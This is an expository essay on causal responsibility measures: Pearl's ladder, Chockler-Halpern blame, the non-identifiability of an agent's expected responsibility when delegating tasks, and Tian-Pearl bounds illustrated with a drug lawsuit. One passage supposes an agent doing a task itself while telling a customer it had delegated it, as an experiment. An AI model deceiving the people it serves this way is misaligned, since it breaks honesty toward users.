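# Estimating one's own blame: which responsibility measures data can and cannot determine

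## Expected responsibility and the three kinds of causal question

A responsibility measure assigns a number to how responsible an agent's action was for an outcome. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about when an action counts as the cause of a harm. Over the past quarter-century, computer scientists have used causal models to turn some of the answers into formulas, so a program can in principle calculate how much responsibility each party bears for a patient's death or an election result.

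These formulas are mostly used after the fact, but an agent can also use them before it acts. Its expected responsibility is how much responsibility for a bad outcome it should expect to bear if it takes a given action. Expected responsibility is hard to learn from data because several of the measures compare what happens in a case with what would have happened in the same case had the agent acted otherwise, and no one can observe both.

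### A drug and two hidden factors

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable of interest, which gives the variable's value as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors, called noise. The noise has a probability distribution, and one full setting of it represents one case, such as one patient or one round of a game. Given the noise, the equations determine every other variable, so all the randomness in the model comes from the noise.

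Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build a small model of this kind around a drug. Let X be 1 if a patient takes the drug and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient dies (they code survival as 1, but blame concerns death). A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. On the drug, resistant patients live and the others die. Off the drug, the outcome also depends on a second hidden factor. In 70 per cent of patients the disease takes its expected course, killing those without resistance and sparing the rest, and in the other 30 per cent it does the reverse. The two factors are independent, and their combinations give four kinds of patient.

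| Kind of patient | Share | With the drug (Y_1) | Without it (Y_0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant, expected course | 17.5% | lives | lives |
| Resistant, reversed course | 7.5% | lives | dies |
| Not resistant, expected course | 52.5% | dies | dies |
| Not resistant, reversed course | 22.5% | dies | lives |

The last two columns hold potential outcomes. An intervention on X replaces the equation that normally determines X with a constant and leaves every other equation and the noise unchanged. The potential outcome Y_x is the value Y takes in a given case after an intervention sets X to x. Each patient has both potential outcomes, Y_1 and Y_0, whichever treatment the patient receives.

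The model also has an equation for who gets the drug. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors give the drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and 10 per cent of the others.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three rungs of a ladder, and the example gives a different result on each. The first rung is about what an observer sees. Among patients who took the drug 26 per cent died, and among those who did not 68 per cent died, so the drug appears to save lives. The second rung is about what follows from an action. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 75 per cent would die, compared with 60 per cent if no one received it. The drug kills more people than it saves, but this doesn't show in the hospital's records because the doctors give it mostly to resistant patients, who survive on it.

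Rung three is about what would have happened in the same case had the choice been different. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2 per cent would have lived had they taken it. Of those who went without it and lived, about 90 per cent would have died on it, so the doctors chose rather well.

Anyone who knows the equations can answer all of these questions by adding up shares of patients, but data alone may not be enough to answer them. A quantity is called identifiable if every model consistent with the available data and the stated assumptions gives it the same value.

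Suppose a statistician has only the hospital's records of blood pressure, prescriptions and deaths. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a rival model that fits those records perfectly. It keeps each patient's actual outcome but makes death depend only on the background factors, not on the drug. In this model, 56 per cent of patients die whether or not they are forced to take the drug. The records are therefore compatible with both a harmful drug and one that has no effect on death, so the drug's effect is not identifiable from the records alone.

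It becomes identifiable if the statistician may assume that blood pressure is the only thing that affects both a doctor's decision to prescribe and the patient's survival, which is false in the rival model. She can then take the death rates separately for patients with and without high blood pressure and average them, weighted by the size of each group, to get the correct 75 and 60 per cent. Or she can run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who takes the drug, and get both figures without that assumption. Such gaps are normal. Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in the causal hierarchy theorem, that data from a lower rung almost never determine everything on the rung above.

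### Degrees of responsibility, and blame as their average

An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) starts from an election in which this test goes wrong. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes for him is a but-for cause of his victory. If he wins 11–0, no single vote changed the result, so by this test nobody caused him to win.

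Their repair is to let the rest of the case vary a little before applying the test. Count the fewest changes to the case that would make the outcome depend on the action, and call that number k. The degree of responsibility is then 1/(k+1), and it is 0 if no permissible set of changes would do. In the 11–0 election five other voters have to switch sides before one voter's choice becomes decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In the 6–5 election no changes are necessary and each of the six has responsibility 1, while the five who voted for Mr. G have none. At 1001–0 the figure falls to 1/501. (Which changes are permissible is a delicate matter when one cause gets in ahead of another, but elections do not raise it.)

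All this concerns a finished case about which everything relevant is known. An agent that has yet to act is usually in the dark in two ways. A doctor may not know whether the patient has high blood pressure, which is uncertainty about the situation, and may not know the side effects of the medicine, which is uncertainty about how the world works. Chockler and Halpern represent both by a list of candidate situations, each consisting of a causal model and one setting of its noise, with a probability attached to each candidate. They define the degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over that list:

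blame for choosing x = sum over candidates of (probability of the candidate) × (responsibility of x for the outcome in that candidate, with the action set to x)

In their example, a firing squad has ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

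Blame in this sense depends on what the agent believed, even if the belief was unreasonable. A marksman who was wrongly certain that his rifle held blanks has responsibility 1 and blame 0. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer might ask the court to use the beliefs a doctor should have had instead of the ones she had. They also say they leave out intentions and the merits of the alternatives, so the number is not a full moral judgment, and "expected responsibility" is a more neutral name for it.

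A larger gap here is that the definition takes the list of candidates and their probabilities as given, without specifying how an agent gets them. Chockler and Halpern remark that "the equations for a given problem are typically obvious", which is fair for their examples, since majority rule is public and everyone knows what a live bullet does. They focus on computation, proving that responsibility can take a great deal of computation in large models even when the model is known. By contrast, Bareinboim and colleagues write that in most practical settings, arriving at a fully specified model is "essentially hopeless". An agent that has to learn how its environment works seems much closer to their case than to an election with a known voting rule.

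Spreading probability over several candidate models does not remove the difficulty, because data cannot shift weight between two models that fit everything the agent could observe equally well. If those models give different degrees of responsibility, the blame figure will depend on the agent's initial weights.

### The smallest case

The problem is easiest to see in a model with two variables, an action X and an outcome Y. Let x be the action in question and x′ its only alternative, and let Y be 1 if the bad outcome occurs. Chockler and Halpern's definition then becomes much simpler.

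For x to be a cause of the outcome in a particular case, the outcome has to occur when the agent does x, so Y_x must be 1. Next come the permissible changes to the rest of the case. The only other variable is Y itself, and forcing Y to 0 would abolish the outcome even with x in place, which their definition rules out. That leaves no changes to make, so k can only be 0, and x is a cause just when switching to x′ would by itself have prevented the outcome, that is, when Y_x′ is 0. Responsibility is therefore 1 in cases where Y_x = 1 and Y_x′ = 0, and 0 in all others. The average of a quantity that is always 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, so the degree of blame comes to

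P(Y_x = 1, Y_x′ = 0).

The expected but-for responsibility is the probability that the outcome occurs if the agent acts and would not occur if it took the alternative. Statisticians call this the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a doctor about to give the drug to a patient picked at random, it is the share of patients in the last row of the table, 22.5 per cent. Patients who would die either way count as zero in the average.

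A two-variable model of one voter's choice and the election result treats the other ten votes as noise, so they cannot be varied. A vote in the 11–0 election then gets responsibility 0 instead of 1/6. Expected but-for responsibility is the blame assigned when the model includes no other causes.

Even this simplified number is on rung three, because it is a probability about two potential outcomes of the same case. A randomised trial shows that 75 per cent of patients die with the drug and 40 per cent live without it. The 22.5 per cent are the patients who would die with the drug and live without it. The trial cannot identify them, because a patient who dies on the drug could belong to either the third or the fourth row of the table, and the death doesn't show which.

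The joint probability of Y_x and Y_x′ requires observing the same outcome under two different actions, and Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, state that no randomised experiment can sample it. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, trace the obstacle to the physical constraint that a single unit can pass through a given causal mechanism at most once. Giving the patient an antidote and starting again does not remove this constraint, because the patient may have developed a tolerance in the meantime, so the second run is in effect a test on a different person. The same paper shows that rung three is more accessible to experiment than researchers used to think. An experimenter can sometimes record what a person would have chosen, then assign the treatment at random, and so learn how it works on people who would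 have refused it. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, examine what else follows from such data. The joint probability is still well defined even though it cannot be sampled, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same distinction between what a model specifies and what a physical procedure could measure.

### Why an agent would want the number

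Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, seeks a definition of responsibility that people can apply to the decisions of AI systems and that the systems can use in making them. He suggests that a natural use is to require a system to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. The system would then have to estimate its responsibility before acting, using its own probabilities. Beckers prefers a different definition of cause from Chockler and Halpern's, and he gives the probability of causing harm lower priority than the probability that the harm occurs. But when the model contains only an action and an outcome, the two definitions of cause agree, and his probability of causing the outcome is the same P(Y_x = 1, Y_x′ = 0).

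An agent choosing between two options can learn from a trial which one carries less expected responsibility. Giving the drug has an expected responsibility of 22.5 per cent for the patient's death, measured against withholding it, and withholding it has 7.5 per cent, measured against giving it. The difference of 15 points equals the gap between the death rates, 75 per cent with the drug and 60 per cent without it, because patients who would die either way add equally to both rates.

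A trial is not enough if the agent has to keep its expected responsibility below some ceiling, or if doing nothing counts as blameless, so that only the 22.5 enters the calculation and not the 7.5. A designer could easily specify rules like these, and an agent that follows them needs the level of expected responsibility itself. It will not have the table of patients to read this level from. It will have records of what happened, and perhaps the results of its own experiments, so the question is which data could determine the level.

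## An agent that can delegate: two worlds no experiment can tell apart

Experiments cannot determine the level of expected but-for responsibility, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent receives a long stream of similar tasks, each of which it can do itself or delegate to another system. The probability of a bad outcome is 0.3 if the agent delegates and 0.2 if it does the task itself. Its designers forbid it to take any option whose expected but-for responsibility for a bad outcome is above 0.15.

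Whether a task ends badly depends on the agent's choice and on a hidden number U. Each task has its own U, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent never sees it.

In world A, a delegated task ends badly when U is below 0.3, and a task the agent does itself ends badly when U is below 0.2. U acts like a measure of how easy the task is. Both systems would fail at the hardest tasks, those with U below 0.2, but only the agent would succeed at tasks with U between 0.2 and 0.3.

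In world B, a delegated task again ends badly when U is below 0.3, but a task the agent does itself ends badly when U is above 0.8. Here U is more like the type of task. The other system is poor at one type and the agent at another, so every task would end well with at least one of them.

Expected but-for responsibility for delegating is the share of tasks that end badly only if delegated. In world A those are the tasks with U between 0.2 and 0.3, a share of 0.1. In world B they are all the tasks with U below 0.3, a share of 0.3. If two independent draws decided the two outcomes instead, the share would be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

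| Kind of task | World A | Independent draws | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends badly either way | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Ends badly only if delegated | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Ends badly only if the agent does it | 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Ends well either way | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Under the limit of 0.15 the agent may delegate in world A and may not in world B. Doing the task itself also carries some responsibility, measured against delegating: 0 in world A, 0.14 with independent draws and 0.2 in world B. If the designers apply their rule to both options, the agent may do as it likes in world A, must do the task itself if the draws are independent, and has no permitted option at all in world B. (As with the drug, only the levels are in doubt: delegating is worse by 0.1 in every column.)

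The agent can try to find out which world it is in. Suppose it tosses a coin for each of a million tasks. In both worlds about 30 per cent of the delegated tasks end badly, and about 20 per cent of the others. A cleverer design does no better, because whatever the agent has seen so far, the next task has a new U and ends badly with a probability that depends only on the choice. If the agent delegates n tasks, of which b end badly, and does m tasks itself, of which c end badly, then that sequence of outcomes has probability

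0.3^b × 0.7^(n−b) × 0.2^c × 0.8^(m−c)

in world A, in world B and with independent draws.

An agent that starts out thinking worlds A and B equally likely will therefore still think so after a million tasks. It would put its expected responsibility for delegating at 0.2 and decline to delegate. An agent that began with 90 per cent confidence in world A would put it at 0.12 and delegate. An agent delegates if the probability it gives world B is below one quarter and declines if it is above, and no experience can change that probability.

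### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two worlds are contrived, but the problem is general, and the causal hierarchy theorem makes precise how general. Bareinboim and colleagues consider models with finitely many observable variables, each with finitely many values, in which no variable causes itself, directly or indirectly. If one such model is true, rung three collapses to rung two relative to it when every model that has the same observable variables and agrees with it on all rung-two probabilities also agrees with it on all rung-three probabilities. (Rung-two probabilities include the observational ones, where nobody intervenes.) The collapse of rung two to rung one is defined in the same way, one rung down.

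The theorem is that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero. To define the measure, Bareinboim and colleagues group together all models that agree on every rung-three probability. A finite list of numbers between 0 and 1 describes each group, so each group is a point in a region of many-dimensional space. The measure is Lebesgue measure, which extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A set of measure zero can still have infinitely many members, as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has infinitely many points and no area. If someone picked a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that it had a collapse would be 0.

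In the delegation example, the four shares in a column of the table add up to 1, so three of them are free to vary and the possible columns fill a tetrahedron. Experiments determine the probability of a bad outcome under each of the two choices, which leaves a line segment of possible columns. When these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, worlds A and B are the two ends of the segment. The segment shrinks to a single point only if one of the probabilities is exactly 0 or 1. The columns where this happens lie along four of the tetrahedron's edges, which have no volume.

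Bareinboim and colleagues give one such exception, in which the outcome copies the choice. If tasks always ended badly when the agent delegated them and never otherwise, its but-for responsibility for delegating would be 1, and a trial would be enough to establish it.

"Almost never" is a statement about volume, and a designer should be careful with it because engineered systems are not random draws from a smooth distribution, and some are deterministic by design. The theorem also gives no size for the gap. If the agent's own failure rate were one in a thousand instead of one in five, at most one task in a thousand could end badly whether or not the agent delegated, and its responsibility for delegating would have to lie between 0.299 and 0.3. This is still not a collapse, but few people would mind so small a difference.

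The proof that rung three almost never collapses to rung two takes two settings of the noise that give different values to some potential outcome, and exchanges those values with a small probability, in a way that leaves the results of every experiment unchanged. In world A, we can take a small share of all tasks from those that end badly either way and an equal share from those that end well either way, and exchange their outcomes for when the agent does them itself. Tasks from the first group now end badly only if delegated, and tasks from the second only if the agent does them itself. Bad outcomes are as frequent as before for either choice, but expected responsibility for delegating has risen by the share taken from each group. When that share reaches 0.2, world A has become world B.

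The method needs only some non-trivial probabilistic relationship between the variables, which nearly every model has. Bareinboim and colleagues also apply it to the drug example from the previous section. Some resistant patients need the drug to survive. If their doctor prescribes it for high blood pressure, they live only if their blood pressure is high, and if their doctor prescribes it only when blood pressure is not high, they live only if it is not. The swap replaces half a per cent of the population from each group with patients who live whatever their blood pressure and patients who die whatever it is. The recorded data and the results of every possible experiment stay the same, but the share of people who would survive with or without high blood pressure rises by half a percentage point.

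Bareinboim and colleagues prove the stronger result that rung two never collapses to rung one. If the variables depend on one another, there is always a rival model like the one in which the drug had no effect on death. If they are independent, a model can include an effect that does not show up in the records.

### Why randomising, more data and a known graph do not help

Randomising corrects for confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both the choice and the outcome, as resistance did in the hospital. The delegating agent has no confounding to correct, because its choices are independent of U. Its ordinary records already give the correct 0.3 and 0.2, so randomising adds nothing.

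More data reduce the error in the estimates of 0.3 and 0.2, but both values are the same in worlds A and B. An agent that knew them exactly still could not tell which world it was in. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, which, unlike estimation error, does not shrink as the sample grows.

Knowing the causal graph, even for certain, doesn't help the agent tell the two worlds apart either. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the second variable's equation uses the first, and a two-headed arrow between variables whose hidden factors are connected. In the delegation example, worlds A and B have the same graph, a single arrow from the choice to the outcome. They differ in how the outcome's equation combines the choice with U, which the graph doesn't show. Bareinboim and colleagues show that if there are no hidden common causes, as here, the graph and the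 observational records together determine the effect of every action. So without confounding, knowing the graph takes the agent from rung one to rung two, which it could have reached by experiment anyway.

The remaining gap can be very wide. In another of their examples, half of the patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it, so a trial finds no average effect. These results fit a model in which the treatment does nothing. They also fit a model in which it reverses every patient's fate, saving everyone who would have died and killing everyone who would have recovered. For a patient who took the treatment and died, the probability that she would have lived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. If a doctor is about to treat a random patient, the doctor's expected but-for responsibility for a death is 0 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

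### What the theorem leaves open

A collapse requires the data to determine the answer to every question on rung three. By the theorem, this happens only in a negligible set of models. Even without a collapse, the data can determine the answers to some of these questions. In the drug example, they determine what proportion of the patients who took the drug would have died without it.

A trial shows that 60 per cent of all patients would die without the drug. In the hospital's records, 71 per cent of patients went without it, and 68 per cent of those died, which accounts for 48.3 of the 60 percentage points. The other 11.7 points must come from the 29 per cent who took the drug, so about 40 per cent of them would have died without it, compared with the 26 per cent who did die. Nobody observed those patients without the drug, yet every model that fits both the records and the trial gives the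 same 40 per cent. The calculation works because the 40 per cent is an average over a group identified in the records, so it doesn't depend on how each patient's outcomes with and without the drug are paired.

Bareinboim and colleagues conclude from their theorem that moving from one rung to the next requires assumptions, and they say explicitly that they do not mean it as a general impossibility result for causal inference. In the delegation example, one sufficient assumption is monotonicity, that the action never prevents, in any individual case, the outcome it tends to cause. Here it would mean that the other system never succeeds at a task the agent would have botched. That leaves only world A, where expected responsibility for delegating is 0.1. Assuming instead that the agent's outcome and the other system's are independent would give 0.24.

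An agent needs some reason to believe such an assumption, and its trials cannot provide one. Trials can sometimes refute monotonicity, since delegating must prevent some bad outcomes if delegated tasks end badly less often than the others. But a higher failure rate for delegated tasks is compatible with both monotonicity and its violation, as worlds A and B show. When two different systems do the same work, monotonicity seems doubtful to begin with, since each probably handles some tasks better than the other. Without an assumption, the agent is left with the whole range from 0.1 to 0.3. The next section gives the general formula for this range.

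### Graphs with assumptions about rung three

Researchers who work with causal graphs have begun to ask how much they can responsibly assume about rung three. Yang and Bareinboim point out that the same graph can stand for weaker or stronger assumptions. In their example, diet affects both body mass and cholesterol. As a model of rung one, the graph implies only that body mass and cholesterol are independent among people on the same diet. On rung two, it also implies that assigning people a diet has the same effect on body mass as one would estimate from the records. On rung three, it also implies that the pair of body masses a person would have on two different diets is independent of the pair of cholesterol levels she would have on them.

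Each step up lets a researcher answer more questions but requires assumptions that are harder, and sometimes impossible, to test. Yang and Bareinboim therefore define two intermediate classes of model between rungs two and three, whose assumptions concern only quantities that an experimenter could in principle sample. They prove that a set of graphical rules is enough to derive everything these models imply.

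Even the strongest reading of a graph is not enough to determine expected but-for responsibility. In the diet example, the rung-three assumptions separate body mass from cholesterol, but they don't restrict how the two potential body masses are related to each other. Applied to the delegation graph, the same reading implies that the agent's choice is independent of the pair of potential outcomes. It doesn't restrict how the two outcomes are jointly distributed, which is exactly where worlds A and B differ. Deciding between them requires an assumption about the outcome's equation itself, such as monotonicity.

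*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* studies rung three for an agent that learns by trial which action brings the highest reward, and that first uses a causal graph to discard options not worth trying. In some systems the agent can also take what the paper calls counterfactual actions, which give different mechanisms different versions of the same input. Suppose a customer reacts to being told that the agent has delegated a task, and the quality of the work depends on whether it really has. The agent could separate the two effects by doing the task itself and telling the customer that it had delegated it (leaving aside whether it should). The paper allows such actions only where somebody has stated the experimental capability that makes them possible. Such a capability doesn't help with the delegated task with a single outcome, because only one mechanism receives the choice and the agent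 would have to give it both versions at once.

### The dispute over rungs two and three

In a review of Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's popular book on causation, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that the line between rungs two and three of the ladder has no justification. He argued that defining an intervention already requires reasoning about what would happen if a variable took some value, so rung two also involves counterfactuals.

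Pearl replied on his blog. According to Barbero and Sandu (2023), in *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals*, he conceded that the difference might not be obvious from the book but maintained that there was a sharp technical one. Anyone who knows the causal graph, he said, can compute rung-two probabilities from observational data, whereas counterfactuals typically require the equations. As stated, this is too strong. Bareinboim and colleagues show that when there are hidden common causes, the graph and the observational data don't always determine even the effect of an action. Barbero and Sandu object instead that, as far as they know, nobody has proved that graphical methods can't be extended to more counterfactuals. If they can be, the line between rung two and counterfactuals might have to move.

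Barbero and Sandu's own argument uses a formal logical language with two kinds of "if". One expresses learning, so if we find out that a patient has a symptom, we restrict attention to the patients who have it. The other expresses acting, where we set a variable to a value and see what follows. Rung-one statements need only the learning "if". Both of the higher rungs, as Pearl draws them, use the two together, but in different orders. For a rung-two question, we might treat a patient and then ask how likely he is to abandon the treatment, given that he develops a side effect. For a rung-three question, we might start with the patients who died after treatment and ask how many of them would have recovered untreated. Barbero and Sandu conclude that this order is the only qualitative difference between the two rungs.

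For the delegating agent, though, the order of acting and observing matters a good deal. If it acts first and then observes the outcomes, it finds in both worlds that 30 per cent of tasks end badly when it delegates and 20 per cent when it does them itself. If it starts instead from the delegated tasks that ended badly and asks how many would have ended well had it done them itself, the answer is a third of them in world A and all of them in world B.

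Barbero and Sandu also prove that every statement in their language reduces to combinations of three simple types: ordinary conditional probabilities, the effects of actions with no further conditions attached, and Pearl's counterfactuals. The second type needs only the acting "if". This partly supports Pearl, because their account keeps a three-level ladder, though its second rung is narrower than his.

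Computer science also offers some evidence of a formal difference. Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, study how hard it is for a computer to decide whether some causal model satisfies a given list of statements about probabilities. If the statements may use addition and a compact notation for long sums, the problem gets harder with each rung, on the usual assumptions about which computational problems are harder than others. If they may also multiply probabilities, the problem is equally hard on all three rungs. Whether rung three is computationally harder than the other two therefore depends on which operations the statements may use, which weakens this support for the ladder.

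This dispute is about how to classify causal questions. Every experiment gives the same results in worlds A and B, but the agent's responsibility differs between them, and putting both kinds of question on one rung would not change that. A more serious objection, which Bareinboim and colleagues attribute to the statistician Philip Dawid, is that rung-three statements may not be meaningful at all. If there is no fact about how a delegated task would have gone had the agent done it itself, then there is no fact about which of the two worlds the agent is in, and a limit of 0.15 on its expected but-for responsibility has nothing to apply to. Bareinboim and colleagues answer that once one grants that a structural causal model can represent a domain, all three rungs exist, however little anyone knows about the model. Someone who does not grant that premise would have to give the agent a measure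 of blame that uses only the 0.3 and the 0.2.

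## A lawsuit over a drug: bounds on whether an action made the difference

An agent that knows only how often each of its options ends badly can still calculate a range for its expected responsibility, such as the 0.1 to 0.3 for delegating. Tian and Pearl (2000) show how in *Probabilities of Causation* and illustrate the method with a lawsuit.

A patient, Mr. A, took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and the manufacturer is now in court. The court has to estimate the probability of necessity, which is the probability, given that the action and the outcome both occurred, that the outcome would not have occurred without the action:

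P(Y_x′ = 0 | X = x, Y = 1).

The probability of necessity applies after the agent has acted and the harm has followed, unlike expected but-for responsibility, which concerns an action that nobody has taken yet.

Both sides bring data. Tian and Pearl made up the figures, which are per thousand patients.

| | Trial: drug | Trial: no drug | Survey: took the drug | Survey: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
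| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The manufacturer relies on the randomised trial, where the drug adds only two deaths per thousand. The plaintiff objects that the trial describes patients in general, whereas Mr. A chose the drug himself and died. The plaintiff therefore offers a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take it. The manufacturer replies that the survey may be badly biased, since terminal patients might prefer the drug if it relieves their symptoms better. It also argues that speculation about what would have happened without the drug is metaphysics.

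Tian and Pearl show that either study alone is compatible with every probability of necessity from 0 to 1. We can't tell from the trial who would have chosen the drug, or from the survey how the people who chose it would have fared without it.

Together, the trial and the survey give an exact answer. Take 2,000 surveyed patients, half of whom took the drug. According to the trial, 14 in every thousand would die if nobody took it, or 28 of the 2,000. In the survey, 28 of the patients who did not take the drug died, which accounts for all 28. So none of the thousand who took the drug would have died without it. Two of them did die, and both would otherwise have lived, so the probability of necessity is exactly 1.

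This assumes that the trial and the survey drew on the same population, and the result is very sensitive to the trial's death count. If 15 in every thousand untreated trial patients had died instead of 14, two more of the 2,000 would have died without the drug, and they could be the same two who died on it. The lower bound would fall from 1 to 0. With 13, no causal model would fit both studies. Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers and that their certainty is "barring sample errors", but a real court would be unwise to ignore that qualification.

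### Eight groups of patients

The general method starts from the four response types in the earlier tables: patients who die with or without the drug, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. Splitting each type by whether the patient chose the drug gives eight groups, whose sizes are the unknowns.

Each piece of data gives an equation about group sizes. The two users who died were patients who die either way or only with the drug, so those two groups of users add up to 2. The trial's death rate without the drug was 14 per thousand, so the patients who die either way or only without the drug, users and non-users together, add up to 28. The equations are linear and no group size can be negative, so a linear programme can find the largest and smallest possible values of a sum of group sizes. Tian and Pearl solved one with symbols instead of numbers, which gave formulas that work for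 any data. The resulting ranges are sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data and assumptions allow.

For the lawsuit, the equations leave these possibilities for the 2,000 patients:

| Response type | Took the drug | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Dies either way | 0 | 0 to 28 |
| Dies only with the drug | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Dies only without it | 0 | 0 to 28 |
| Lives either way | 998 | 942 to 970 |

The court needs only the first column, which the data determine completely. In general, the probability of necessity lies between

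max(0, [P(Y = 1) − P(Y_x′ = 1)] / P(X = x, Y = 1))

and

min(1, [P(Y_x′ = 0) − P(X = x′, Y = 0)] / P(X = x, Y = 1)),

where P(Y = 1) is the death rate among people left to choose for themselves. Here the lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1.

Expected but-for responsibility for giving the drug to a random patient depends on both columns. Between 4 and 32 of the 2,000 patients would die only with the drug, so the expected responsibility is between 0.002 and 0.016. The trial alone would have given the same range, so the survey that allows the court to be certain about Mr. A doesn't help a doctor decide whether to give the drug to the next patient.

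Tian and Pearl also discuss a Mr. B, who has survived without the drug and wonders whether to start taking it. He is one of the 972 survivors in the second column, of whom between 2 and 30 would die on the drug, so his risk is between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent. The 0.2 per cent death rate among users and the trial's 1.6 per cent are rates for different groups. Measuring his risk directly would require a randomised trial among people like him. The calculation assumes that whatever makes a patient susceptible stays the same until he switches, which Tian and Pearl think is reasonable for patients but much less so for economies.

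### What experiments alone determine

An agent that has run trials but has no record of free choices has only the four response types to work with, and only two equations. The sharp bounds on its expected but-for responsibility are then

max(0, P(Y_x = 1) − P(Y_x′ = 1)) ≤ P(Y_x = 1, Y_x′ = 0) ≤ min(P(Y_x = 1), 1 − P(Y_x′ = 1)).

The action makes the difference only in cases that end badly with the action and would end well with the alternative. The share of such cases therefore can't exceed the share that end badly with the action or the share that end well with the alternative, and the smaller of these is the upper bound. The lower bound assumes that as many as possible of the cases that end badly with the action would have ended badly anyway. If 30 per cent of delegated tasks and 20 per cent of the others end badly, the lower bound is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the upper bound is the smaller of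 0.3 and 0.8, which is 0.3. Worlds A and B reach these two bounds.

The width of the range works out to the smallest of four probabilities, those of a bad and of a good outcome under each of the two options. It is 0.2 for the delegating agent and 0.25 for the drug in the first section. For the drug in the lawsuit it is only 0.014, though the upper end of that range is still eight times the lower end.

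The bounds therefore meet only in the exception from the previous section, where one option always or never ends badly. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, quote a description of this as "a most unusual state of affairs". They also state that, for the bounds to meet with combined data, the exception has to hold separately among people who would choose the action and among people who wouldn't. In the lawsuit it holds only for the patients who chose the drug, none of whom would have died without it. Among the others, 3 per cent would die with the drug and 2.8 per cent without it, so their responsibility figure and the overall one both remain ranges.

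### Monotonicity and the courts' rule of thumb

Monotonicity removes the range by assumption, because it means that nobody dies only without the drug. The gap between the two death rates then consists entirely of people the drug kills, and expected but-for responsibility is

P(Y_x = 1) − P(Y_x′ = 1),

which is 0.002 for the drug and 0.1 for delegating. This is also the lower bound from the trial. Every case that the action rescues has to be balanced by another case that it ruins, or the gap would be smaller than it is, so an agent that wrongly assumes monotonicity always understates its responsibility.

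If, in addition, nothing confounds the choice with the outcome, the probability of necessity is

[P(Y = 1 | x) − P(Y = 1 | x′)] / P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 − 1/RR,

where RR, the relative risk, is the death rate with the action divided by the death rate without it. Epidemiologists know this as the excess risk ratio. Tian and Pearl complain that people often call it the "attributable fraction" without stating either assumption.

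Courts have often held a defendant responsible when the relative risk is above 2. At a relative risk of 2, the formula gives 1 − 1/2, or one half, and above that causation is more probable than not. Tian and Pearl show that without monotonicity the same expression is still a lower bound, provided there is no confounding. A relative risk above 2 then establishes that the harm was more likely than not due to the action, but a lower one doesn't establish the opposite. The delegating agent, with a relative risk of 1.5, would not be held responsible under this test, even though its probability of necessity could be anywhere from one third to 1.

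The excess risk ratio does much worse in Mr. A's case, where the right answer is 1. The relative risk in the trial is 16/14, or about 1.14, which gives an excess risk ratio of 0.125. In the survey the drug looks strongly protective, and the ratio is −13. Tian and Pearl derive a correction for confounding, which adds [P(Y = 1 | x′) − P(Y_x′ = 1)] / P(X = x, Y = 1). Here that is 14, and −13 + 14 gives 1. The correction uses data from both studies, and either one alone would have been of little use.

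Trials alone cannot confirm monotonicity, as the two delegation worlds showed. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) describes a method for choosing which further evidence to collect, where each option has a cost. Ordinary trials have finite costs, but the share of rescued cases can have an infinite cost, because a researcher can only assume its value "on substantive grounds".

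Data on free choices allow an indirect test of the assumption that the action never prevents the outcome. If the assumption holds, the outcome is most frequent when everyone acts and least frequent when no one does, so its frequency among people left to choose must lie between the two trial results. The lawsuit's data pass this test, since 0.015 lies between 0.014 and 0.016. Passing proves very little, though, because the table of eight groups still allows for as many as 28 patients who would die only without the drug.

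A failure is much more informative. *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* (Li and Pearl, 2022) gives an invented example of a bad failure, although the paper doesn't present it that way. In the example's vaccine trial, 53 per cent of vaccinated people escape a virus and 48 per cent of unvaccinated people do. The vaccine therefore makes the difference for between 5 and 52 per cent of people. But among people free to choose, only 20 per cent escape. So at least 33 per cent caught the virus and would have escaped it if vaccinated. These people can't have been vaccinated, so the vaccine would have made the difference for them. An upper bound from the same data narrows the range to between 33 and 41 per cent.

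Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective. But the same argument applies to the 48 per cent. At least 28 per cent of people caught the virus and would have escaped it unvaccinated, so they must have been vaccinated, and the vaccine must have caused their infection. A company that advertised the first figure would have to answer for the second. (The other explanation for such a result, which Tian and Pearl mention, is that the trial and the records come from different populations. With a real vaccine, that would be the one to investigate first.)

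### Covariates, partial diagrams and more than two options

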